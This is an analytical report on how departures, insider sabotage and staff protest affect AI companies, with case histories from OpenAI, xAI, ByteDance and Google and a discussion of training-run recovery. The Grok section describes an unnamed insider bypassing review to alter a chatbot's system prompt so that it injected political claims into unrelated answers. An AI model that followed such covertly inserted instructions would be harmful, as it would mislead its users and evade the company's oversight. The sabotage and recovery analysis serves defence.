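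Unlike experts who die, those who resign can hand over their work, answer questions later or come back. Nourry and colleagues cite research on 18 open-source projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. A company that settles a dispute with its staff might get a larger share of them back, since it can offer them money and their old jobs.

Experts who leave can also join a competitor together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. If a group of AI researchers moves to a rival together, as some have done, their old company loses the team, but the team can still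 contribute to frontier development. Deaths and dismissals are a better guide to what would happen if the same people left AI research altogether.

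## Case histories: departures from AI companies

AI companies have lost enough senior people since 2020 for outsiders to compare what happened next. That comparison requires a common measure of how good each company's models are. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one such measure. It combines scores from many tests into a single scale, so that people can compare models released years apart.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier. A company's position on a given date is its best model's score minus the best score from any other company. The margins of error for recent models are mostly two or three points either way, so a change of one point means little. The data end on 13 August 2026, only a few months after that year's departures.

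### OpenAI in 2020 and 2024

A group of OpenAI staff left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. OpenAI was far smaller then, so their departure was a serious loss, although it is unclear what share of its researchers left.

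OpenAI kept releasing models. It released Codex, which writes code, and DALL-E, which makes pictures, in 2021, and InstructGPT in January 2022. An older edition of Epoch AI's index, which goes back to December 2021, puts InstructGPT 5.4 points behind the best model from any other company, and GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, 7.7 points ahead.

An improvement that large in two months mostly reflects release dates and thin data, not resignations more than a year earlier. Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate from before 2023, and the margin of error for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. The index also has no score for OpenAI from before the split, so nobody can calculate whether the company gained or lost ground. But it clearly remained competitive. GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the index for about a year, longer than any later model, according to Epoch AI.

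OpenAI lost a second group of leaders in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned in May and founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left in September and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, moved to Anthropic in May, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, did the same in August.

OpenAI led its nearest rival by 1.6 points at the end of May 2024 and by 2.4 points a year later. It lost first place twice in between, to Anthropic for most of the summer of 2024 and to Google for about two weeks in spring 2025. During that year it also released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

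OpenAI released an early version of o1 four months after Sutskever left and in the same month that Murati did, so both were probably there for much of the work on it. A company can keep using its former leaders' ideas for a while, as the coauthors of dead scientists seem to have done. But OpenAI still led by 3.1 points in September 2025, a year after Murati's exit and 16 months after Sutskever's. If losing them hurt the company, the damage was too small or too slow to push it out of first place by then.

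### Meta's recruitment drive

In mid-2025 Meta tried to catch up with the frontier by hiring. Its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 14.5 points, or about a year, behind. Meta offered some researchers packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even more than a billion (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). It hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines.

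Meta then added nothing to the index until Muse Spark in April 2026. By the end of June 2026 it was 9.9 points behind the leader, 4.6 points closer than a year earlier. It narrowed the gap despite losing Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who had clashed with its leadership over the direction of research. Meta also had a new head of AI and was spending enormous sums on data centres, so the gain can't be due only to the new researchers.

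The companies Meta hired from fared very differently over the year. OpenAI went from 1.7 points ahead to 0.8 behind, Anthropic from 4.5 behind to 0.8 ahead, and Google from 1.7 behind to 7.9 behind. Losing a few people out of thousands probably mattered less than everything else the companies were doing, because if Meta's recruitment had been the main influence on all three, it would have had to help Anthropic and hurt Google.

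### xAI loses every co-founder

Elon Musk founded xAI with eleven other people, and all eleven have reportedly left. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm. Tony Wu, head of the reasoning team, and another co-founder resigned within a day of each other in February 2026, after which Fortune (2026) reported that half of the original twelve founders had left.

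The remaining co-founders followed within seven weeks. Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, left in March. According to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), the last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who headed the pre-training team, and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk.

xAI was 6.5 points behind the leader at the end of March and 6.3 behind in mid-August, but the gap widened in between. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored about three points lower than the February model, and by early July xAI was more than ten points behind. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 then narrowed the gap. Nobody has published evidence that the departure of the pre-training lead caused the lower April score, and the margins of error for the February and April models overlap.

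Much else changed at xAI in those months. SpaceX bought it in February, valuing it at $250 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk divided the staff into four product areas. A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. He may have pushed some of the founders out as part of this, in which case he presumably thought xAI would do better without them.

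### Thinking Machines Lab

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rehired three members of Thinking Machines' founding team: co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and researcher Sam Schoenholz. The next day, reports named two more researchers who were leaving Thinking Machines, one of them also for OpenAI. Accounts of Zoph's exit differ. Mira Murati, Thinking Machines' chief executive, told staff she had dismissed him, while OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that he had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving.

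Thinking Machines had only one product at the time, a tool for adapting other people's models. It released its own first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July. The better of the two was 12.3 points, or about ten and a half months, behind the leader. The company had no earlier model to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the departures delayed Inkling. The delay may have been anything from a week to half a year.

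### Google and Alibaba

Noam Shazeer, joint head of Google's Gemini models and a co-inventor of the transformer, announced on 18 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, said he was moving to Anthropic.

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, four of Google's most famous engineers and researchers, left together in August to found a company called Discovery Loop, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. At the same time, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. Google had planned to launch the flagship version of the latest Gemini in June but still had not released it.

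Shazeer's resignation probably didn't cause that delay, since a model due in June should have been almost finished by the time he left. Google had also started falling behind before he resigned. It led the index in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, but by the end of June it was 7.9 points behind, with a model from February. Shazeer may have left partly because Google was falling behind. In mid-August, after two releases in the smaller Flash series, Google was 5.4 points behind, and at the end of September it announced Gemini 4.

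Jumper's move would barely affect this index even if it greatly harmed Google, because the index measures general-purpose models and he was best known for work on proteins.

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Alibaba was 9.2 points behind at the end of that month and 6.1 points behind in August, after releasing Qwen 3.7 Max and Qwen 3.8 Max. There is no sign in either model that the team struggled without him, though a team can follow an existing plan for a few months after its leader leaves.

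### The cases compared

Positions in the table show how many index points a company was ahead of or behind the best model from any other company at the end of the month. The August 2026 positions are as of 13 August.

| Company and date | Who left | Where they went | What the company released next | Position at the time | Position later | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, around the end of 2020 | Dario Amodei and at least six others; share unknown | Founded Anthropic | Codex, DALL-E, InstructGPT | No score | January 2022: 5.4 behind; March 2022: 7.7 ahead | More investment from Microsoft |
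| OpenAI, May to September 2024 | Chief scientist, chief technology officer, a co-founder and others; a small share of staff | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Anthropic | o1, o3, GPT-5 | May 2024: 1.6 ahead | May 2025: 2.4 ahead | Move to reasoning models |
| Meta as recruiter, mid-2025 | Gained researchers; lost LeCun | LeCun founded a company | Muse Spark | June 2025: 14.5 behind | June 2026: 9.9 behind | New head of AI, more compute |
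| Companies Meta hired from, mid-2025 | A few researchers at each large company | Meta | GPT-5 series, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and later | OpenAI 1.7 ahead, Google 1.7 behind, Anthropic 4.5 behind | June 2026: OpenAI 0.8 behind, Google 7.9 behind, Anthropic 0.8 ahead | Rapid growth |
| xAI, to March 2026 | All 11 co-founders other than Musk | OpenAI, a venture capital firm and elsewhere | Grok 4.3 Beta, 4.5 and 4.6 | March 2026: 6.5 behind | August 2026: 6.3 behind | Purchase by SpaceX, reorganisation |
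| Thinking Machines, January 2026 | Two co-founders and three others; share unknown | Mostly OpenAI | Inkling, Inkling-Small | No model | August 2026: 12.3 behind | Search for new funding |
| Google, June 2026 | Joint head of Gemini, head of AlphaFold; two people out of thousands | OpenAI, Anthropic | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | June 2026: 7.9 behind | August 2026: 5.4 behind | New leadership and four more exits in August |
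| Alibaba, March 2026 | Technical lead of Qwen; share unknown | Unclear | Qwen 3.7 Max, 3.8 Max | March 2026: 9.2 behind | August 2026: 6.1 behind | Larger models, new versions every few months |

In every 2024 and 2026 case where the index allows a comparison, the company that lost people held or improved its position. But most of the 2026 improvements can be explained by the fact that no model beat the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June, which gave every company behind it two months to catch up by mid-August.

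Comparing each company's gains with the usual pace at the frontier removes this effect. At that pace, 14 points a year, a company would have gained 5.2 points between the end of March and mid-August. Alibaba gained more, at 7.1 points, and xAI slightly less, at 4.1.

The result also depends on the date chosen. Meta was 25.5 points behind the day before Muse Spark came out and 6.0 points behind the day after. Its researchers had made that progress more gradually, but the index counts a model only once other people can test it. A company that has lost its best researchers can also look healthy for months while it releases work they had already finished.

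These comparisons can't prove that a departure caused anything, or that it did no harm. The cases are few, and each company changed its leaders, products or budget at about the same time. People choose when to leave, unlike the scientists who died suddenly. Journalists also tend to write about famous people, so an engineer whose exit delayed a company's work by three months might never make the news. Measuring the effect of Sutskever's resignation would require knowing how OpenAI would have done if he had stayed.

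The cases rule out the claim that a frontier company collapses when its best-known researchers leave, but they provide much less evidence about short delays. If losing Murati and Sutskever had delayed OpenAI by a month, the index would have moved by about one point, well within the margin of error.

### Small companies and large ones

Departures should hurt small new companies more than large ones, because each person is a larger share of the staff and is more likely to be the only one who understands some part of the work.

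Departures can also make it harder for a new company to raise money, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation and was reportedly discussing a new round at $50 billion when its co-founders left. A former OpenAI researcher whom Kahn and Goldman interviewed suspected that OpenAI had made the hires partly to disrupt that fundraising. In the economics literature's models of research, a company that loses staff keeps its compute, but a start-up that can't raise its next round may lose both.

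These cases are only weak evidence that departures slow a company's development. Thinking Machines was well behind the leaders, but it might have been even if its whole team had stayed. Kahn and Goldman point out that new companies have trouble getting enough chips and can't match the cash that Google or Meta pays. Those problems would slow a start-up's model development as well as drive away its staff. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing by January 2026, after losing Gross, but Sutskever had said that it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough before releasing any product.

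OpenAI in 2020 is the best counterexample, because it was fairly small, lost its head of research and several colleagues at once, and went on to build GPT-4. xAI was also young, and it lost a larger share of its founders than any other company in the table. Both had money and a great deal of compute. Judging by these cases, a company's resources seem to matter at least as much as its size.

### Do leavers draw others after them?

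Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* says that one major departure can set off more, and that one or two important hires can attract others. Departures do cluster. Three people left Thinking Machines on one day, and two xAI co-founders resigned within a day of each other.

Departures can also cluster without anyone following a colleague out. If a company reorganises or merges, or its shares become easy to sell, several people may decide to leave in the same week for the same reason. Where they go next helps to show whether they were following each other or reacting to the same event. Colleagues who go to the same new employer have probably discussed it, or the employer has recruited them as a group.

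By this test, Anthropic's founders, the Thinking Machines group and the founders of Discovery Loop left together in the full sense. Zhang and a close colleague, Haotian Liu, may have done so too. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Liu left xAI at about the same time as Zhang. But xAI's founders left over almost two years and their known destinations differ, so they seem more likely to have had a common reason to leave than to have left together. Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves a day apart but worked on different things and chose rival companies, so one probably wasn't following the other.

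When colleagues leave as a group, the loss is larger because they could often have covered for each other. A company is probably most exposed to group departures when the colleagues all came from the same previous employer and still have friends there.

### Does the knowledge arrive elsewhere?

According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers bring a new employer more than technical knowledge. They also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running very large experiments, and the ability to recruit. Meta is the most encouraging case for an employer hoping to gain these through hiring. Its best score rose by 19.5 points in the year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, while the best score in the industry rose by 13.9. Muse Spark appeared about nine months after the main wave of hiring, which would have been long enough for the new staff to affect it.

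Know-how took longer to produce results at companies that started from nothing. Anthropic's founders knew how OpenAI had built its largest models, yet Claude 2, released in July 2023, was still 6.7 points below GPT-4. Anthropic caught up in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, about three years after the company began. Thinking Machines released its first models about a year and a half after its public launch, and they were roughly as good as the world's best models from the previous autumn. Founders have their know-how from the first day, but they still have to raise money, rent machines, write code and hire a team.

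Know-how can also return to a company when former employees do. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz took what they knew from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, then returned to OpenAI with whatever they had learned at Thinking Machines. By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again.

Anthropic is the most important case for the frontier as a whole. Its founders left OpenAI partly over how fast to release powerful models, and in June 2026 their company had the highest score on the index. Nobody can tell whether AI would have advanced faster or slower if they had stayed, since they might have strengthened OpenAI or persuaded it to wait. But their departure created a second company at the frontier, which limits how much any later loss at OpenAI can delay frontier development. In mid-August 2026, the gap between the two companies was 0.8 points, about three weeks of progress and well within the margin of error.

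When people leave an AI company and start a strong rival, frontier development depends less on any one company's staff. Sutskever's and Murati's companies may eventually become strong rivals, but by August 2026 neither had a model near the frontier.

### Losses from safety teams

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control and prevent people from misusing them. Their departures may affect which systems a company builds and how carefully it checks them more than how fast it works.

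OpenAI's losses in 2024 are the best documented. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future, more powerful systems and that only about 16 remained. Those who had left included Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI dissolved the "superalignment" team that Sutskever and Leike had led, which was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people.

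Kokotajlo's count is an estimate by a former employee who was a critic of the company. It depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current products. Some members of the dissolved team moved to other teams and continued similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety. Still, by his count, the group lost nearly half its members in a few months, a far larger share than OpenAI's research staff lost as a whole.

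Losing safety staff should have sped OpenAI up if they had mainly slowed development, but slowed it down if its products depended on their work. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, such as stopping them from writing malicious software, came from people working on the safety of future ones. Both effects may have been real and partly cancelled out. The index can't settle the question, because OpenAI's position on it barely changed and it doesn't measure how safe a model is.

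Kokotajlo described people "sort of individually giving up" rather than acting together. When people leave one at a time, they put little pressure on a company, because it never has to face them all at once. Their departures may also change the views of those who remain. Kokotajlo warned that opinion inside a company follows the majority, and each resignation by a worried researcher shrinks the worried minority.

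More such departures followed in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Neither departure visibly affected when the companies released their next models.

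### What employers pay to keep people

The sums companies offer are a rough sign of how much they value a person. The largest known price is for Shazeer, who left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him back with part of his team, but he stayed for less than two years. *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, puts the figure at about $2.7 billion. The price also covered other people and the use of Character.AI's technology, so it overstates what Google would have paid for him alone.

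An employer can pay a researcher sums like these and still expect their departure to cause only a short delay, rather than one of months. Anthropic spent an average of about $340 million a week on compute in the first half of 2026. At a company with that budget, a $300 million package would pay for itself if the researcher's judgement prevented just one week of wasted experiments, out of the roughly 200 weeks in a four-year contract.

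Pay also reflects things other than lost progress. A company may offer high pay to impress the next recruit, to keep a researcher away from a rival, or because it has to match another offer. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the exits from Thinking Machines were mostly about money, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages".

Employers often grant shares that vest, meaning that staff receive them gradually over several years. Staff who resign lose the shares they have not yet received, which gives them a reason to stay. But Google and Meta have offered some researchers shares that vest much faster, in some cases so fast that the researchers could sell them within months. This helps the companies recruit from rivals, but it gives the recruits less reason to turn down the next offer.

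The other main tool is the non-compete term, which bars departing employees from working for a competitor for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce non-competes in almost all cases, which helps explain why companies there compete so heavily on pay. British law allows reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and had kept paying them during that time.

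A company that pays someone not to work for a year must think a rival would gain more from that person than the salary costs. The length of the ban also roughly indicates how long the company expects the knowledge to stay useful. At the recent pace, the frontier moves about 14 points in a year, which is more than the gap between Anthropic's best model and Inkling-Small. Much of what a researcher knew about current methods would therefore be out of date by the time they started the new job.

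Most of the people in these cases were soon working on AI again, for a rival or for a company of their own. But while a researcher is serving out a non-compete, neither the old employer nor the new one has their help, so for a few months they are as absent from frontier research as if they had left the field.

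## Case histories: sabotage by insiders and recovery from it

Far fewer sabotage cases than resignations have become public. The best documented case of sabotage at an AI company centred on an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu became an intern at ByteDance in 2021 and worked on image generation in its commercial technology department. The company dismissed him in August 2024 but announced it only in October, after posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged its AI training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that the posts put the damage at up to $10 million, though the article's headline states that figure as fact.

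ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training. But it called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed.

In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance accused the intern, Tian, of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources (Xu 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The company reported him to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances. It also sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* notes that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. An unnamed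 insider cited in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* said ByteDance went to court because Tian kept denying everything.

凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that Tian forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he lost the wages in addition to that sum.

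Neither figure is a good measure of the harm. If Tian is right about the award, it reflects his pay and the lawyers' bills rather than lost training. The 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) is one party's claim, although legal experts cited by TechNode thought it was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $1.1 million pays for 1,000 chips for about 23 days, and $10 million pays for the rumoured 8,000 chips for about 26 days. The dispute over the money may therefore be mostly about how many chips were involved.

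### Three accounts of the same events

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted stopping another intern's programs. He called this wrong but said the intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and shutting down their work. Former colleagues responded with a document that accuses him of far more. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), by the Chinese technology commentary account 字母榜, compares the document with Tian's version and the company's.

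| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| How often | Not stated | About five times | Repeatedly, for months |
| What suffered | A research project | One intern's experiments | Two research projects |
| Why | Unhappy with the team's sharing of resources | Anger at the other intern's behaviour | His own project was short of chips |

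The court found that Tian broke his contract, but it has not published its judgment, and no court has upheld the further accusations in the document. 凤凰网科技 checked three of the document's signatories and found that they had been interns at ByteDance. Two were lead authors of one of the projects. They were well placed to know what happened, but they also say Tian harmed them. Tian has a reputation to protect, because investors recently valued his new AI company at $200 million. ByteDance had reason to understate the damage in public and overstate it in court.

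According to the document, the first project affected was LlamaGen, an image generator that used no more than 100 chips. Its developers fixed one problem by replacing a component with a fresh public copy, but didn't find the cause. The trouble later moved to Goku, a bigger video generation project. At first Goku's training stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours at a time, and eventually the team couldn't run any meaningful experiments.

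For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock, and they met every morning and evening to discuss their findings. The document says Tian, whom the team now accuses of causing the faults, attended some of the meetings about them. If so, the team was sharing its findings with Tian.

On 30 July a team member found suspicious code on one machine. The next day another member found more, and everyone working on the faults dropped their other tasks to compare the code with the failures of previous months. According to this account, the team spent months looking for a technical fault but needed only two days once it had evidence that a person was responsible.

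Both projects survived, and their developers published LlamaGen in June 2024 and Goku in February 2025. According to the document, Goku was the main target from May to July, so even if the team lost all of that time, the sabotage delayed one research project by about three months. There is no public evidence that ByteDance's main models were late. The sabotage almost certainly did not delay the frontier, because OpenAI had shown its video generator, Sora, two months before Goku began.

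### Grok's altered instructions

Unauthorised changes at xAI were discovered much faster. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. xAI soon explained that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process at about 3.15 that morning and changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each question.

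In a similar incident that February, users discovered that Grok's instructions included a line to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval, thinking it would help. If he was right, this was a well-meant mistake rather than sabotage. Nobody outside xAI knows the motive for the change in May.

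Neither change touched the model's weights, so xAI only had to restore the old prompt text. The company was embarrassed but didn't lose any training work. After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers day and night.

Sabotage of a public chatbot is easier to notice than sabotage of a training run because so many people use the chatbot. Someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa can tell at once that something is wrong. Only a few people monitor a training run, and the metrics they watch often look abnormal for reasons other than sabotage. Even a public fault can last for hours, though. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update of its own that had been live for 16 hours.

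### Why theft is different

Theft can go unnoticed for much longer and may not slow the victim down. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect and run them. He was also building ties with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

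Google still had every page that Ding copied, and it launched its first Gemini model in December 2023, the month he resigned. If he had instead spent those eleven months damaging the documents, Google would have had to check everything its staff had since built from them.

### What ordinary faults show about recovery

Most public evidence about restarting a training run comes from accidents. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times, about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 stops, for jobs such as maintenance, and 419 were unexpected. It traced about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to do substantial work by hand only three times.

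A year later, ByteDance researchers reported that a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on productive training, which means losing less than three days in 90. The run used fewer chips than Meta's, so fewer parts could fail, but ByteDance's approach probably helped too. When its software can't quickly identify a faulty machine, it replaces several suspect machines with spares and continues training, and engineers find the exact cause later. The software can also return to an earlier version of the code.

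This works best for faults that stop a run. Recovery is harder when a fault spoils the result without stopping the run, because the software may not detect it.

Meta's figures also provide a rough check on the story of Goku. At Meta's rate of unexpected stops, a run on 1,000 chips would fail about once every two days. Tian's former colleagues say that his project used 1,000 chips or more and that Goku began with about the same share. Interruptions every day or two could have been ordinary faults, which helps explain why nobody suspected sabotage at first. Interruptions every two or three hours would be about twenty times as frequent as Meta's rate implies, too frequent to be explained by hardware faults. They could still have been caused by bugs, which are common in new software.

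### A fault noticed in an hour, or after ten days

The training time a fault costs is the sum of two parts:

time lost = time since the last sound checkpoint + time to find the fault and restart

A sound checkpoint is one saved before the fault began. Suppose a 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, and a fault begins half an hour after one of them. Staff notice an hour later, so they have to repeat an hour and a half of training. If they stop the run and take four hours to find the fault and restart, they lose five and a half hours, or about 0.25% of the run.

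Suppose they notice the same fault only after ten days. They must repeat just over ten days of training, and the search will probably take longer because they have ten days of other people's changes to look through. If the search takes three days, they lose 13 days, or more than 14% of the run. With as many chips as Meta used, at $2 an hour each, the fault would cost about $180,000 in the first case and $10 million in the second.

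The second case also depends on the company still having a checkpoint from before the fault. The team that trained models on the Aurora supercomputer kept only two checkpoints at a time. That is enough to recover from a crash, but after ten days both copies would contain the fault. If the fault began on day 30 and staff noticed it on day 40, they would have to restart training from the beginning. Including three days for the search, they would lose 43 days.

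Keeping one checkpoint from each day would avoid this. If each took up 5 terabytes, 90 days' worth would need 450 terabytes of storage, which is cheap compared with the chips.

If staff don't know when the fault began, they can use the daily checkpoints to find out. They test the middle one of the 90 to see which half of the run the fault began in, then test the middle of that half, and so on. Seven tests are enough to find the last sound checkpoint. This only works if staff have a test that distinguishes sound checkpoints from damaged ones. Without one, the safe choice is to go back further than necessary and repeat some good training along with the bad.

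### Why slow detection costs so much

In both cases the fault might be a single wrong line of code that takes a minute to correct. Almost all the harm comes from what the company does before it notices. Every extra day adds a day of training to repeat and more experiments whose results nobody can trust. Some of those results will already have influenced decisions. If researchers dropped a good idea because it did badly in a faulty experiment, it will stay dropped after the code is corrected unless someone thinks to try it again.

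The search also takes researchers away from other work, much as a temporary departure would. If a tenth of a company's researchers spend two months looking for a fault, the economists' formula, with equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 1, gives a delay of about three days for the company as a whole. A project whose entire team is searching could be delayed by the full two months.

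In 2018, a former engineer at the networking company Cisco damaged the systems behind its Webex Teams service, shutting down more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks. He later pleaded guilty. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on staff time to repair the damage, more than the roughly $1 million it refunded to customers.

### What each precaution restores

A company that keeps every past version of its code, with a record of who changed what and when, can restore the code in minutes. The record also helps to date a fault and shows who might be able to explain it. But restoring the code doesn't repair the models or results that the faulty code has already produced, so the company still needs old checkpoints.

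Code review, in which a second person has to approve each change, is mainly a way to prevent damage. It also helps with recovery, because at least one colleague has already read the code and has some idea of what it should do. But as the Grok case shows, review only protects a company if nobody can bypass it.

Separate backups restore data, weights and checkpoints. An insider with access to both the originals and the backups could damage both, so they need separate access controls as well as separate locations. Access rules that protect weights from theft can therefore also make them easier to recover after sabotage.

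In a recovery drill, staff practice restoring a system from its backups to learn whether the backups work and how long a real recovery would take. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, accidentally deleted the company's main database while trying to fix a problem. GitLab had five ways of backing up or copying its data, and none of them worked properly. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier for another purpose. The site was down for about 18 hours, and users permanently lost some of what they had added since that copy. A drill the month before would probably have revealed the faulty backups.

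People should take turns leading the drills. If only one engineer has ever restored a large training run from an old checkpoint, the company will recover much more slowly when that engineer is away or under suspicion.

### How much the record leaves out

There is very little public evidence of sabotage at AI companies. The ByteDance case involves research projects rather than a company's most important model, and its central facts are still in dispute. The changes to Grok didn't affect training. No public case shows an insider damaging a frontier company's largest training run. Such sabotage may be rare, or companies may have dealt with it privately.

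Companies have good reasons to keep sabotage quiet, since admitting it may alarm customers and investors and show other insiders where the company is weak. ByteDance confirmed Tian's dismissal two months after it happened, when rumours forced the company to respond. Without the rumours, the public might not have heard of the case until the lawsuit, if at all.

Cases that nobody detects are also missing from the record. If the former colleagues are right about LlamaGen, its developers repaired damage from sabotage in March 2024 without realising it was deliberate. They would have remembered it as an ordinary fault if the later investigation had not led them to re-examine it. If, for illustration, companies detected a third of all cases and a quarter of those became public, only one case in twelve would be public.

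The missing cases could make sabotage look more or less harmful than it is. Companies probably fixed some within hours, and counting those would lower the average delay. Others may have done lasting damage that staff blamed on a poor training recipe.

Investigators who have found a saboteur can also make the opposite mistake and blame that person for every failure of the past few months, including those that would have happened anyway. Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and nobody has suggested sabotage.

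## Case histories: refusal, protest and pauses in training

Refusal should leave a better public record than sabotage, because staff who refuse to work want their managers to know. The record includes many petitions, several resignations in protest and one threatened mass walkout, but hardly any cases of AI staff stopping work.

### Two decisions that staff reversed

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. The following April, employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 people signed it, about 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week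 later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The signatories hadn't threatened to strike, but Google had reason to fear more resignations, because it was competing for a small number of AI researchers. Conceding also cost Google little revenue. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and Google hoped it might grow to $250 million a year, which was still less than 0.25% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

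Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military work, and that managers postponed the feature. This is a rare example of refusal delaying technical work at a leading AI company, though it delayed one feature rather than a model.

The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. The protesters kept Google out of this work for some years, but the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

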